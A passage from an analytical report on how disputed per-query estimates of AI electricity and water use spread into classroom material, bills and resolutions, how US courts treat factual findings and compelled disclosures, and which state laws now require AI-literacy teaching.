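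Bennett and Royce (2025), in *The Carbon Cost of Our Clicks*, a post on the National Science Teaching Association's blog, avoid the problem by quoting no per-query figure. Instead, pupils multiply the power of their own device by the time they spend on a task, so a 30-minute AI chat on a 50-watt laptop gives 25 Wh. This method leaves out the data centre, which is the part that differs between tasks. Half an hour of streaming on the same laptop would give almost the same result, yet the post supplies a model conclusion, beginning "From my data, I infer", that streaming uses nearly twice as much energy as an AI chat. Pupils could not get that from the method. Ten typed questions at 0.3 Wh each would add about 3 Wh in the data centre to the laptop's 25 Wh, and a class that saw both numbers would learn that the laptop uses most of the electricity.

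Bennett and Royce's post also says that the world's data centres used about 460 TWh in 2022. The IEA's original sentence, reproduced in Open Legal Blog Archive's *The IEA Electricity 2024* (2024), gives that total for data centres, cryptocurrencies and AI together. EPRI's report puts cryptocurrency mining alone at around 110 TWh that year. A pupil who compared the 460 TWh with the IEA's later figure of 415 TWh for data centres in 2024 would conclude that their electricity use had fallen.

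The other statement is that a large data centre can use "millions of gallons" of water annually, comparable to a town of 30,000 people. At the 300 gallons per household per day in Edutopia's guide, such a town would use more than a billion gallons a year, so "annually" is probably a slip for "daily".

A project in Denver shows that pupils can make a reasonable argument without the bottle claim. CBS News' *Denver students push to implement more sustainable AI practices* describes high-school students who taught classmates about data centres and were petitioning against one in their city. The student quoted on resources spoke only of "large amounts" of energy and water. The reporter added that large data centres can use up to 5 million gallons of water a day, citing the Environmental and Energy Study Institute, which Sentient lists among the groups that spread the bottle claim.

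OpenAI's page for educators, *Environmental Impact of AI* (2025), dismisses the 3 Wh figure as often based on speculation and gives Epoch AI's 0.3 Wh instead. That number is sound for a short question to GPT-4o. But OpenAI kept it when updating the page in June 2026, although the free version of ChatGPT then ran on a newer model. The page also omits Epoch AI's much higher estimates for long documents and gives no figure for water. OpenAI promises on the page to engage "transparently", but it relied on an outside estimate of its own product, though only it could have published a measurement.

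OpenAI gains if teachers think its product uses little electricity. EPRI, by contrast, belongs to an industry that sells electricity, and forecasts of rising demand help utilities argue for new power stations. Sentient's article on the bottle ends by urging readers to eat less meat, an argument that works better if chatbots use little water. Luccioni and colleagues traced the claim that AI can cut global emissions by up to 10 per cent to a 2021 report by the Boston Consulting Group. That report gave a range of "5 to 10%" without a detailed calculation, and people again kept only the top figure. Google later paid for a second report that repeated the claim.

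These interests are a reason to check a figure, but they don't determine whether it is right. For a short typed question, the figure that suits OpenAI is much closer to the metered evidence than the one that suits the electricity industry. But a teacher who relied on OpenAI's page for agents or long documents would be badly misled.

### What legislators wrote

Legislators have rarely used per-query figures, and few enacted laws, if any, quote one. The findings of the 2026 bill before the U.S. Senate contain none, and its sponsors credit their energy and water totals to the Department of Energy. Legislators probably leave out per-query figures because their bills regulate buildings, for which totals are the relevant quantity.

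Markey had introduced an earlier version, the *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2024*, in the U.S. Senate in February 2024. The wording of the findings changed in the 28 months between the two versions.

| Subject | 2024 bill | 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| AI and energy use | AI "has the potential to greatly increase" it | AI "greatly increases" it |
| Data centre growth | "contributes to" pollution, water consumption and land-use changes | "can contribute to" air and water pollution, energy demand, water scarcity and land-use changes |
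| Quality of the estimates | "currently uncertain" | No such finding |
| Energy demand | No figure | Tripled in a decade; expected to double or triple again by 2028 |
| Water | No figure | 16 to 33 billion gallons a year by 2028, for hyperscale sites |
| Household electricity prices | No finding | Up "as much as 13 percent" during 2025 |

The drafters made the wording on pollution more cautious, so they did not simply make everything sound worse. The firmer statement about energy is also defensible, because AI's total electricity use is clearly rising. The sponsors did not narrow the ranges either. "Double or triple" is a fair summary of Berkeley Lab's projection for the department, which puts demand in 2028 at 1.8 to 3.3 times the 2023 level.

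Removing the finding on uncertainty is harder to defend. The top of Berkeley Lab's range is still nearly twice the bottom, and the 2026 sponsors still ask the Environmental Protection Agency to study the same impacts. Doubt about the numbers is a good argument for making companies report them, but the sponsors may have thought that admitting it would weaken the case for the bill, which made the voluntary reporting of 2024 mandatory.

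The finding that prices rose by "as much as" 13 per cent is also flawed. A national average can change by only one amount between two dates, so "as much as" makes sense only if 13 per cent is the highest of several results, perhaps the change in one state or from January to the most expensive month. Annual figures suggest a much smaller rise, with retail prices outpacing inflation by only 2.5 per cent in 2025.

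In a resolution submitted to the U.S. House of Representatives, Representative Ro Khanna of California writes that AI data centres could use "up to" 32 billion gallons of water a year by 2028. This is close to the Senate bill's upper figure of 33 billion, but Khanna gives no source and no lower figure. He also applies the number to AI data centres, while the senators wrote about hyperscale facilities. The two categories overlap, but hyperscale sites also run ordinary cloud services. The lower figure matters because at 16 billion gallons, the bottom of the Senate bill's range, hyperscale sites in 2028 would use slightly less water than all American data centres use on site today, and at 33 billion they would use nearly twice as much. Few readers will realise that "up to 32 billion" is consistent with both outcomes.

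A Republican Party of Texas resolution on data centre cooling opens by stating that "each" AI data centre "is projected to require up to five million gallons of water per day". CBS News had reported that large data centres can use that much. The Texas drafters turned an upper limit for large sites into a forecast for every site. By comparison, Google's data centres in The Dalles used about 1.5 million gallons a day in 2025, and all of Hillsboro's data centres together used about 300,000.

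The resolution's remedy fits the smaller numbers better. The party wants three linked pits per site, holding about 100,000 gallons apiece, for recycling cooling water. At 5 million gallons a day, 300,000 gallons would last less than an hour and a half. The plan could still work because water can be recycled many times, but at a site that really needed 5 million gallons, evaporation alone could empty the pits quickly. The Texas resolution is a request to the state legislature, and Khanna's would express an opinion of the House without creating duties. If lawmakers copied the word "each" into a binding rule, such as one on how much storage a site must build, companies with small data centres would have to pay for the mistake.

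Per-query figures do appear in less binding official documents. The bottle figure reached the Indiana survey's handout, and the IEA used 2.9 Wh in its January 2024 report. The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, uses 0.2 Wh per chatbot request in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*. The report describes its calculation as "back-of-the-envelope" and concludes that typical chatbot use needs negligible energy, then considers a future in which a billion people each have ten AI agents. A legislator who wanted an international body's figure for a finding in a law would thus have found 2.9 Wh in 2024 and 0.2 Wh in 2025, a more than fourteenfold difference, and could have cited a respectable source for either.

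### A thousandfold error and its correction

In *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao wrote that Google's proposed data centre in Cerrillos, near Santiago in Chile, could need more than a thousand times as much water as the town's population. Masley challenged the number in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*. WIRED (2025) reported that Hao acknowledged the error on Twitter in November 2025 and thanked Masley for raising it. In December she published the corrected text with her calculations.

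The mistake came from a Chilean government document that Hao (2025) used for the town's water use. It gave figures in litres that were really in cubic metres, which made them 1,000 times too small. Google's environmental filing allowed the data centre 169 litres a second, or about 5.33 billion litres a year. That is 1.045 times the roughly 5.10 billion litres that residents used in 2019. A rough check would have caught the error, because the misprinted figure works out at 0.16 litres a day for each of the town's 88,000 people, less than a glass of water. The correct unit gives a plausible 159 litres. Hao accepted the criticism that she should have made such a check.

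Hao also changed a sentence about the whole industry. She had written that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027, but the estimate was for withdrawal. She replaced "consume" with "use", described the water as predominantly fresh, and explained that the figure includes the water needed to generate electricity.

Masley and Hao still disagree about Cerrillos. Google could have drawn at most 169 litres a second, and Masley estimates that it would realistically have drawn about a fifth of that, or 0.22 times what residents used. Hao declined to scale the maximum down, because researchers have not agreed by how much to do so and because companies can ask for more water later, as Amazon did in Spain when it sought a 48 per cent increase for three data centres. She therefore now writes that the data centre "could use more water than the entire population". That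 is accurate, but it compares a permitted maximum with residents' actual use over a year. Data centres' peak use is often several times their average, so Masley's estimate is probably closer to what the site would have drawn in a normal year, though no one can check it because the data centre was only a proposal.

This claim was corrected within weeks because one author was responsible for the sentence and could trace it to one document. She also set out the old and new wording and the arithmetic linking them. Nobody can do the same for the bottle-of-water estimate. Ren can withdraw it, but hundreds of writers and teachers have their own versions, many without a model, date or source that would let a reader trace them to him.

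## What a factual claim does in a statute, and how courts test it

Karen Hao rewrote a sentence in her book when she learned that a figure in it was wrong, but a sentence in a statute stays until the legislature changes it, and judges and officials may rely on it in the meantime. American courts accept a good deal of doubt about the facts behind ordinary business regulation, but much less when a law requires a company to state those facts to its customers. They hardly examine the facts in public-school lessons.

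### What a finding does

A factual finding in a statute creates no duty. If Congress declared that an AI answer uses a bottle of water, no company would have to do anything differently. But judges use findings to interpret the rest of a law, and in *Sutton v. United Air Lines* (1999) the Supreme Court relied partly on a number in a finding to decide who could sue.

The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 opened with a finding that some 43 million Americans had disabilities. Twin sisters who were severely short-sighted but saw normally with glasses sued United after it refused to hire them as pilots. The Supreme Court ruled against them, holding that disability should be judged with aids such as glasses in use. It rejected guidance from federal agencies that supported the sisters. The 43 million figure was one of Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's three reasons. More than 100 million Americans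 needed corrective lenses, so she reasoned that Congress would have written a much larger number if it had meant to protect them all. She admitted that the exact source of the figure was unclear. In 2008 Congress removed it and told courts to ignore the effect of most aids, though not of ordinary glasses.

A per-query figure could cause the same kind of trouble. Suppose a law told an agency to regulate AI services with "significant" water use, and included a finding that AI uses half a litre per answer. Campaigners could argue that Congress meant to cover every chatbot, while a company whose service used 5 ml per answer could argue that Congress had in mind services that used a hundred times as much. Both would be relying on an estimate that Shaolei Ren, who made it, no longer defends for current systems.

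Legislators also write findings to help a law survive a legal challenge. When NetChoice, a trade association that represents Meta, YouTube and other internet companies, sued over Colorado's social-media warnings, the Colorado Attorney General (2025) began describing the law with the legislature's declared purpose, "research-based education and interventions" on young people's brain development. Later drafters reuse findings, as the sponsors of the U.S. Senate's data centre bill did when they revised their 2024 text.

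European Union recitals have a similar role with firmer limits. EU treaties require legislators to give reasons for their acts, so a regulation with no recitals would be open to challenge. But the EU's Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a preamble has no binding force and cannot justify departing from the articles that follow. Judges turn to recitals mainly when an article is ambiguous. A wrong number in a recital could therefore affect how judges read a vague article, but it could not override a clear one.

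### Facts inside duties

Companies can ignore a mistaken finding in a statute, but they must comply with a legal duty even if it rests on a mistaken fact. California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, requires businesses with ten or more employees to warn people before exposing them to any chemical on a state list of carcinogens. A business is exempt if it can prove by calculation that a lifetime's exposure would give cancer to no more than one person in 100,000. According to *NAWG v. Bonta* (2023), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, each violation carries a penalty of up to $2,500 a day, and private citizens can sue. A company that relies on its own calculation may have to hire experts to defend it in court.

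Legislators don't have to prove that a threshold is right. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), a case about an exemption from cable-television rules, the Supreme Court held that lawmakers may regulate business on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". The 50-megawatt line in the Senate bill would almost certainly pass that test, so the owner of a 51-megawatt data centre could ask Congress to change it but would have little hope in court.

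### How much doubt a law can survive

Courts require more support for a factual claim when a law affects a constitutional right, such as freedom of speech. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1997), cable companies challenged a 1992 law that made them carry local broadcast stations. Congress had claimed that without the law cable companies would drop many of these stations, some stations would fail, and the 40 per cent of households without cable would have less to watch. Congress's evidence for this claim, which was largely a prediction, included a 1988 survey in which 280 of 912 stations reported that cable systems had dropped them or refused to carry them. The Supreme Court had sent the case back in 1994 for more evidence, and after 18 months of further fact-finding it upheld the law by five votes to four. The majority asked whether Congress had drawn reasonable inferences from substantial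 evidence, not whether it was correct. The four dissenters thought the majority deferred too much to Congress.

In *Gonzales v. Carhart* (2007), the Supreme Court voted five to four to uphold a federal ban on one method of late abortion, even though some of the findings Congress made to support it were false. Congress had found that no medical school taught the method and that doctors agreed it was never medically necessary. Trial evidence contradicted both claims. The majority wrote that "uncritical deference" to the findings would be inappropriate, but it held that legislatures have wide discretion where medicine is uncertain, and doctors disagreed about whether the method was ever the safest choice. The Court has since ended the constitutional right to abortion, but it relied on the same principle in *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025), when it upheld Tennessee's limits on medical treatment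 for transgender minors.

California lost *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) by seven votes to two. The state had banned the sale of violent video games to minors, claiming that the games made children more aggressive, and relied on studies by the psychologist Craig Anderson and others. In one kind of study, children who had just played a violent game made louder noises for a few minutes than children who had played a non-violent one. The Court objected that nearly all the research showed correlation and not causation. The effects were also small, and Anderson had found about the same ones from Bugs Bunny cartoons. California asked for the deference Congress had received in *Turner*, but the Court refused because the cable law had not depended on what the stations broadcast, while California was restricting games for their content. A state that restricts speech for its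 content has to prove a direct causal link. Justice Stephen Breyer, who dissented, attached long lists of studies on both sides and would have deferred to the legislature.

Scientific doubt worked in Congress's favor in 2007 and against California's in 2011, mainly because the burden of proof had shifted. To judge whether an uncertain fact will hold up in court, a drafter therefore needs to consider how the law uses it as well as how good the studies are.

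*Brown* also shows how a label can become untrue. California had required an "18" sticker on violent games. Once judges had struck down the ban on selling those games to minors, the sticker would arguably have given buyers the false impression that such sales were illegal, as the Ninth Circuit recalled in a later ruling.

### "Purely factual and uncontroversial"

Courts apply a separate test, from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), when a state requires a business to give its customers information. An Ohio lawyer had advertised for clients injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, and promised that they would owe no legal fees if they lost. The advertisement did not mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require lawyers to disclose this. The Court protects advertising mainly because customers benefit from the information,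 so a seller has little right to withhold a plain fact about the service.

Courts apply the lenient test only if the required disclosure is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and concerns the seller's own product or service. The state then has to show only that the disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial public interest and not unduly burdensome. If the disclosure is commercial but disputed, the state must meet an intermediate test, showing that the disclosure directly advances the state's aim and goes no further than necessary. If the disclosure isn't commercial, courts apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive.

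A true statement can still fail the condition, as *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) showed. California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, including ones opposed to abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost family planning, including abortion, with a telephone number. The notice was accurate, but the Supreme Court refused to apply the lenient test because the notice was not about the clinics' own services and abortion was a controversial topic. Lower courts have since disagreed about how broadly to apply the ruling. According to an analysis in Lawfare, the same disclosure rule's chance of being upheld can now vary greatly depending on which test a judge picks.

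The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, defines a statement as uncontroversial if there is no good-faith scientific dispute about its truth and it is not an integral part of a live political or moral debate. A per-query figure could fail either condition.

### Glyphosate, mobile phones and pornography

Glyphosate is the main active ingredient in the weedkiller Roundup. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified it as "probably carcinogenic", based on limited evidence in humans and sufficient evidence in animals. Proposition 65 requires California to list substances that IARC classifies as carcinogens, so the state listed glyphosate. California's own health-hazard office had twice concluded that glyphosate in drinking water was unlikely to cause cancer, and regulators in the United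 States, the European Union, Canada, Japan and elsewhere also disagreed with IARC. The disagreement is partly due to the difference between hazard and risk. IARC assesses hazard, which is whether a substance could cause cancer at some dose, while Proposition 65 is meant to warn people of risk, which is the chance of cancer at the doses they actually encounter.

Farm groups and Monsanto, Roundup's maker, sued. California kept rewriting the warning to meet the judges' objections, and none of its versions survived.

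| Version | What it told buyers | Why judges rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard warning | Glyphosate is "known to the State of California to cause cancer" | Buyers would not know the special legal meaning of "known" |
| First rewrite, 2018 | California law lists glyphosate as causing cancer | Essentially the same message |
| Second rewrite, 2018 | IARC found a hazard; the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had tentatively found none | Implied that the evidence was at least evenly balanced |
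| Third rewrite | Kept "known to cause cancer" but explained IARC's evidence and the EPA's disagreement | Still gave one side of the dispute the state's backing |
| State regulation, 2022 | Dropped "known"; reported IARC's view, the EPA's view and that "other authorities" agreed with the EPA | Still implied an even balance, and used "risk" where IARC had found only a hazard |

The Ninth Circuit majority accepted that each sentence of the last version might be true, but held that the overall message was disputed. California also failed the intermediate test, because it could have put its view on its own website or paid for advertisements. Judge Mary Schroeder dissented. She thought all five sentences were accurate and wanted the trial court to consider them first.

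The dissent has a good point, because the state had moved from asserting a claim to reporting a dispute, and the majority treated the two much alike. The majority also relied on the EPA, although another Ninth Circuit panel had vacated part of the EPA's glyphosate decision the year before. And it cited *Brown* as support for the view that a state can't regulate commercial speech on disputed evidence, which stretches a case about games as expression. Still, the listing rule had put California on IARC's side when IARC was nearly alone in its view. Critics of the ruling worry more that it gives companies an incentive to manufacture a scientific dispute to escape a warning. The majority replied that this dispute was not manufactured.

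Berkeley had more success with a 2015 ordinance on mobile phones. It required shops to tell buyers that carrying a switched-on phone in a pocket or bra might expose them to more radio-frequency radiation than federal guidelines allow, and that the manual explained safe use. The ordinance also contained findings, including a claim that consumers were generally unaware of the manufacturers' advice. The findings bound no one, and the legal challenge was to the notice. The Ninth Circuit let the notice stand in 2019 because the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) already required manufacturers to give buyers the same information. According to Courthouse News, the majority reasoned that the notice did not force shops to take sides in a heated political controversy.

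Every sentence in Berkeley's notice was true, but the notice could easily have misled readers. The FCC sets its exposure limit about 50 times below the level at which heating harmed laboratory animals, and says that exceeding the limit does not necessarily make a phone unsafe. Judge Michelle Friedland argued in dissent that the notice as a whole told buyers that carrying a phone in a pocket was dangerous, and that too many such warnings teach people to ignore real ones. The city had already deleted a sentence claiming a greater risk for children, after a judge blocked it for conflicting with federal law. In 2020, after the FCC told the trial court that the notice overstated the danger, the court struck down the rest because it also conflicted with federal law. San Francisco had lost its own case in 2012, when the Ninth Circuit accepted that the facts in the city's phone leaflet were accurate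 but objected that the leaflet also gave advice on reducing exposure, which buyers might take as the city's opinion that phones were dangerous.

Texas went much further in a 2023 law that required pornographic websites to warn, among other claims, that pornography "is proven to harm human brain development" and increases the demand for prostitution and child exploitation. The Fifth Circuit treated the sites' landing pages as commercial, which should have helped the state, but in March 2024 it found the health claims too disputed for the lenient test and blocked the warnings. That same month, it upheld graphic pictures on cigarette packs against a First Amendment challenge, because nobody seriously disputes that smoking causes the diseases they show. The Supreme Court upheld the Texas law's age checks in 2025, but the warnings were not part of that case.

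### Social media, food and chatbots since 2025

Colorado tried to avoid prescribing the wording of a doubtful claim. Its 2024 law required social-media companies to inform users under 18 about the effects of social media on health and the developing brain, but let each company choose its words, provided that peer-reviewed articles or a state resource bank supported them. A company could comply by showing a notice after an hour's use in a day, or between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and repeating it every 30 minutes. Companies risked penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

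In *NetChoice v. Weiser* (2025), Judge William Martínez of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado blocked the state's requirement that social media companies inform minors about the effects of social media. He held that strict scrutiny applied because the companies would have to give an opinion on a matter of social, political and scientific concern, which was not commercial speech. The companies could choose their own wording, but that made no difference because they still had to speak. He did not decide whether social media harms children. According to AEI's *Government Compelled Speech and the Groundhog Dayification of Social Media Regulation*, he also pointed out that Colorado could have given minors the information itself.

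The evidence on social media was mixed. The then Surgeon General wrote in 2023 that social media may benefit some children and also pose a profound risk of harm, according to MediaPost's *Court Blocks Colorado Law Requiring Social Media Warning Labels*. A warning that gave only the second half would quote the statement accurately but leave out part of its meaning. The State of Utah, 42 other states and the District of Columbia backed Colorado's appeal, while the Center for Democracy & Technology and other groups told the appeals court that the message was "neither factual nor uncontroversial", according to MediaPost's *Digital Rights Watchdogs Blast Colorado Warning Label Law* (2026). Colorado dropped the appeal on 2 December 2026, according to *NetChoice v. Weiser* (2026), a notice from the Washington Legal Foundation, which supported NetChoice. The ruling therefore stands, but it is a preliminary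 decision by one trial judge and binds no other court.

NetChoice is now using it elsewhere. Minnesota's similar law was on hold at the start of July 2026 (Hoggard, 2026, *Minnesota social media warning label law blocked*), and the state was still defending it in August. In November NetChoice asked a federal judge to strike down New York's version, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*.

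Companies sometimes lose disclosure cases. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Court Says X Must Disclose Its Content Moderation Policies* describes a decision favouring a New York law that makes the social network X publish its own rules. Unlike Colorado's law, the New York law requires X to report something it already knows, rather than what science shows about its users.

A Texas food law failed in court for reasons closer to the problem with the water figures. It required products containing any of 44 ingredients to carry a warning that authorities in Australia, Canada, the European Union or the United Kingdom advised against an ingredient in the product. A federal judge blocked the law in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Texas Law Requiring Food Warning Labels Likely Unconstitutional* (2026). WLF (2026), which celebrated the result, notes that the label named neither the ingredient nor the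 reason for the foreign objection, and that most of the ingredients were lawful in America.

Courts have yet to produce a comparable body of rulings on chatbot warnings, but cases will probably follow. Legislators in 27 states filed 78 chatbot bills in the first weeks of 2026, according to Baker Botts' *AI Chatbot Regulation* (2026). Courts have also not settled whether a chatbot's answers are protected speech. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that they are, but in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit over a teenager's death, a Florida judge refused to dismiss the claims on First Amendment grounds. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed that decision.

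### A label for the bottle of water

If a state made every chatbot print "this answer used a bottle of water" under its replies, a company challenging the law would first argue that the label was not commercial speech. The conditions in Martínez were whether the compelled words were an advertisement, referred to a particular product and served the speaker's economic interest. The water label meets only the second. But it describes a physical fact about a service, much like the mercury and country-of-origin labels that other courts have reviewed leniently, so the state would have a fair chance on this point.

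The label would then lose on the facts. Metered evidence suggests that a typical text answer uses about a quarter of a millilitre of water on site and perhaps one millilitre with power plants included, and Ren's own revised figure is 15 ml. "Up to a bottle of water" would be no safer, because it would still mislead everyone who asked a short question, even though some very long jobs may use that much. Reporting the dispute ("some researchers estimate a bottle, companies say a few drops") would look fairer but would resemble the last glyphosate warning, which implied that two unequal positions were equal.

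The label most likely to survive a court challenge would give the company's own measured figure, calculated by a method set by a federal agency, and state what the figure counts. It might read "0.3 ml, cooling water only". Berkeley's notice similarly passed the speech test because it repeated information that a federal agency already required. Few users would change their habits after reading such a label, so legislators who hoped to discourage chatbot use might well lose interest in it.

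An EU legislature would have more room to act on uncertain evidence. In *Afton Chemical* (2010), a maker of a manganese fuel additive challenged a limit on the additive and a label reading "Contains metallic additives". The Court of Justice upheld both, reasoning that legislators may act on inconclusive studies when a real risk of harm remains. But the label stated only what was in the fuel and made no claim about how much harm the additive did.

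### Why school lessons escape the test

American courts repeatedly tell states to deliver disputed messages themselves, and public schools are one place they do so. Courts generally treat a public body as the speaker when it decides what to teach, and the First Amendment does not stop a government from choosing its own message. The Supreme Court reasoned this way about state universities in *Rosenberger v. University of Virginia* (1995).

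The Texas State Board of Education refused to approve an environmental science textbook by Daniel Chiras after conservative groups attacked its treatment of the environment. Chiras and a student sued. In *Chiras v. Miller* (2005), the Fifth Circuit held that choosing textbooks was the state's own speech, so Chiras had no right to a place on the approved list and the student had no right to have the book chosen. The judges did not need to decide whether the book or its critics were right about the environment.

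Teachers have little more power than authors. In *Mayer v. Monroe County Community School Corporation* (2007), an Indiana teacher told her class during a current-events discussion that she had honked her horn in support of a peace demonstration, and later lost her job. A federal appeals court ruled that a school system can regulate teachers' classroom speech because it pays for that speech. A teacher who thinks the bottle figure is wrong can ask the school board to drop it, but probably has no constitutional right to refuse to teach it.

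A state's control over lessons still has some limits. A state can't use its curriculum to promote a religion, and a federal judge ruled in 2017 that Arizona had acted out of racial hostility when it shut down a Mexican American studies programme. In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), the Supreme Court held that parents with religious objections were entitled to withdraw their children from lessons using certain storybooks while their case continued. None of these rules requires a lesson to be accurate. If a state told its schools to teach that one AI answer uses a bottle of water, a court would be unlikely to strike down the lesson just because the number was wrong.

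The oldest limit comes from *West Virginia v. Barnette* (1943), in which the Supreme Court held that schools could not force pupils to salute the flag. NetChoice (2026) quotes the ruling in arguing against Minnesota's warning labels, but it still protects pupils too. A school could teach the bottle figure and mark down a pupil who gave a different number in a test, but it could not make the pupil sign a declaration that using chatbots is wrong.

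## Laws that require schools to teach about AI

American courts rarely examine whether a school lesson is accurate, so legislators and education officials largely decide which claims about AI schools teach. Since 2024, several states have passed laws that bring AI into the classroom. None of the laws below requires schools to teach a specific fact about AI. Most name it as a subject and leave the content to a state board or school district, which may borrow from international frameworks or from AI companies' material.

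### Topics, skills and claims

A topic requirement specifies a subject that schools must teach but not what is true about it, for example "Schools shall teach about AI's use of energy and water." A skill requirement specifies what pupils must be able to do, such as explain why two estimates of AI's energy use differ. A claim requirement specifies a factual statement that pupils must learn, for example, that one AI answer uses a bottle of water.

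If a law requires teachers to teach a specific claim and new measurements contradict it, they have to teach an error or break the law. A requirement to cover a topic doesn't have this problem, but a school can satisfy it with one poor lesson. Requirements to teach a skill go out of date slowly, but pupils may have nothing to practise on. For example, a class can't compare the energy use of two chatbots if neither company publishes it.

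### What the states have enacted

FutureEd, a think tank at Georgetown University, counted 71 bills on AI in classroom teaching, in 27 states, during the 2026 session (*Legislative Tracker*, 2026). Eleven had become law by 10 June, and FutureEd describes seven of them. Only three, one from Alabama and two from Utah, add AI directly to pupils' courses or to the standards for those courses. The other four, from Idaho, Maryland, Oklahoma and Virginia, mainly require state guidance, district policies or pilot programmes. Idaho's education department must also recommend AI literacy standards, according to the Education Commission of the States, which advises state policymakers.

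North Carolina's law took effect on 1 July, which probably brings the total to at least 12, or 13 if FutureEd left out the act that Connecticut's governor signed on 2 June. The figure of 71 includes bills that had already failed.

California passed its law earlier, in 2024. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2876* (2024) defines AI literacy as the "knowledge, skills, and attitudes" associated with how AI works and how to use it, "including its limitations, implications, and ethical considerations". That definition covers topics and skills and leaves plenty of room for lessons on risk, but the law doesn't require schools to teach any of it. The Instructional Quality Commission, which recommends curriculum frameworks to the State Board of Education, "shall consider" adding AI literacy to the mathematics, science and history-social science frameworks when it next revises them after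 1 January 2025. The commission could decide against adding it. If it does add AI literacy, schools could still cover "implications" with lessons on the water that data centres use or on plagiarism.

Connecticut's requirement is firmer. From the 2026–27 school year, public schools must teach computer science, including AI and emerging technologies, according to Government Technology's *What Connecticut's New AI Law Means for K-12 and Higher Ed*. The act specifies little beyond the topic. Districts decide what to teach, in which grades and whether to create a separate course, and pupils don't need the subject to graduate. Patrice McCarthy, who heads the state's association of school boards, expects pupils to meet it "at one or more times" during their schooling. The act also has detailed rules on the dangers chatbots pose to minors, including limits on chatbots that manipulate them emotionally,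 but those rules apply to companies. As Government Technology describes it, the curriculum provision names no risks.

Alabama's H.B. 329 requires students to take a computer science course that includes AI to graduate from high school, starting with the class of 2032, which enters ninth grade in 2028. Utah's H.B. 218 creates a required digital skills course in grade 7 or 8 that covers AI literacy, cybersecurity and digital privacy. Both laws require schools to teach a topic. A second Utah law, H.B. 273, comes closer to requiring a skill, because its digital literacy standards include "critical evaluation of digital content", according to FutureEd's summary. A pupil who had learned that skill could check the bottle-of-water claim.

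Maryland's S.B. 720 puts the main duty on officials. The state education department must develop and regularly update guidance on AI, and districts must adopt matching policies and appoint AI coordinators. S.B. 720 also makes AI literacy part of the state's work on preparing pupils for college and careers.

The North Carolina General Assembly's *2026 Appropriations Act* (2026) requires the State Board of Education to add AI standards to the computer science curriculum, including "best practices for using AI tools responsibly". Schools must use the new standards by 2028–29, and the board must update them every two years. The updates are meant to keep up with advances in AI, so the board could add a lesson on the newest tools without correcting an outdated energy figure. The Friday Institute at North Carolina State University will write ten hours of online training that teachers must complete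 by June 2028.

The Hawaii Legislature's failed *SB 2212* (2026) was the most prescriptive bill of the group. It would have required pupils in grades eleven and twelve to pass a course of at least six weeks before they could graduate. The bill listed seven things the course had to cover, most of them phrased as skills, such as "analyzing the ethical implications" of AI. It would also have created an advisory council of representatives of "the local artificial intelligence industry", but it left the number of members blank. The council would have designed the certification that every AI literacy teacher needed, coached the teachers afterwards and chosen resources for the courses. The bill reserved no seats for teachers or independent scientists. The Senate referred it to committees on 26 January 2026, and it went no further.

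The table classifies the seven measures. The quoted words for California and Hawaii come from the bills, and the other quotations come from summaries by FutureEd, Government Technology and the North Carolina General Assembly.

| Measure | Key words | Kind of requirement | Who decides the content | When lessons begin | Risks named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2876 (2024) | "shall consider incorporating AI literacy content" | Duty to consider a topic and skills | Instructional Quality Commission, then the State Board of Education | No date | "limitations, implications, and ethical considerations" |
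| Connecticut act (2026) | "AI and emerging technologies" | Topic | School districts | 2026–27 | None in the summary |
| Alabama H.B. 329 (2026) | "approved computer science course that includes AI instruction" | Topic | State education officials, who approve courses | In time for the class of 2032 | None in the summary |
| Utah H.B. 218 (2026) | "digital skills course including AI literacy" | Topic | Probably the state board, which sets AI standards under H.B. 273 | No date in the summary | Cybersecurity and privacy, as neighbouring topics |
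| Maryland S.B. 720 (2026) | "develop and regularly update AI guidance" | Mainly a duty on officials | State education department | No date in the summary | None in the summary |
| North Carolina S.L. 2026-41 | "best practices for using AI tools responsibly" | Topic, with one skill | State Board of Education | By 2028–29 | Irresponsible use, by implication |
| Hawaii S.B. 2212 (failed) | "analyzing the ethical implications" | Skills and topics | Education department, with an industry council choosing resources | 2027–28 | Ethics |

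Hawaii's bill is the only one of the seven that mentions the environment. It would have had pupils analyse AI "as it relates to the State's history, environment, and culture". The sponsors may have meant Hawaii's natural surroundings, in which case a lesson on using AI to monitor coral reefs would have met the requirement. FutureEd's descriptions of the other bills don't mention energy or water. When sponsors list harms, they choose ones that pupils encounter on a screen. Another Hawaii bill, H.B. 2466, would cover misinformation, deepfakes and mental health, and Virginia's H.B. 171 adds AI-generated content to lessons on internet safety.

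Pupils will therefore hear about AI's electricity and water only if somebody below the legislature puts the subject in.

### The European Commission and OECD framework

A state board that has to teach "AI literacy" needs a list of what to cover. The European Commission and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that runs the PISA school tests, presented the most prominent one on 18 June 2026. It sets out 19 competences in four groups, with basic, intermediate and advanced levels for each competence (European Commission, *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners*). More than 2,000 people from over 100 countries commented on the 2025 draft (Rowe 2026, *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*). The framework is not binding, and its publishers expect countries to adapt it.

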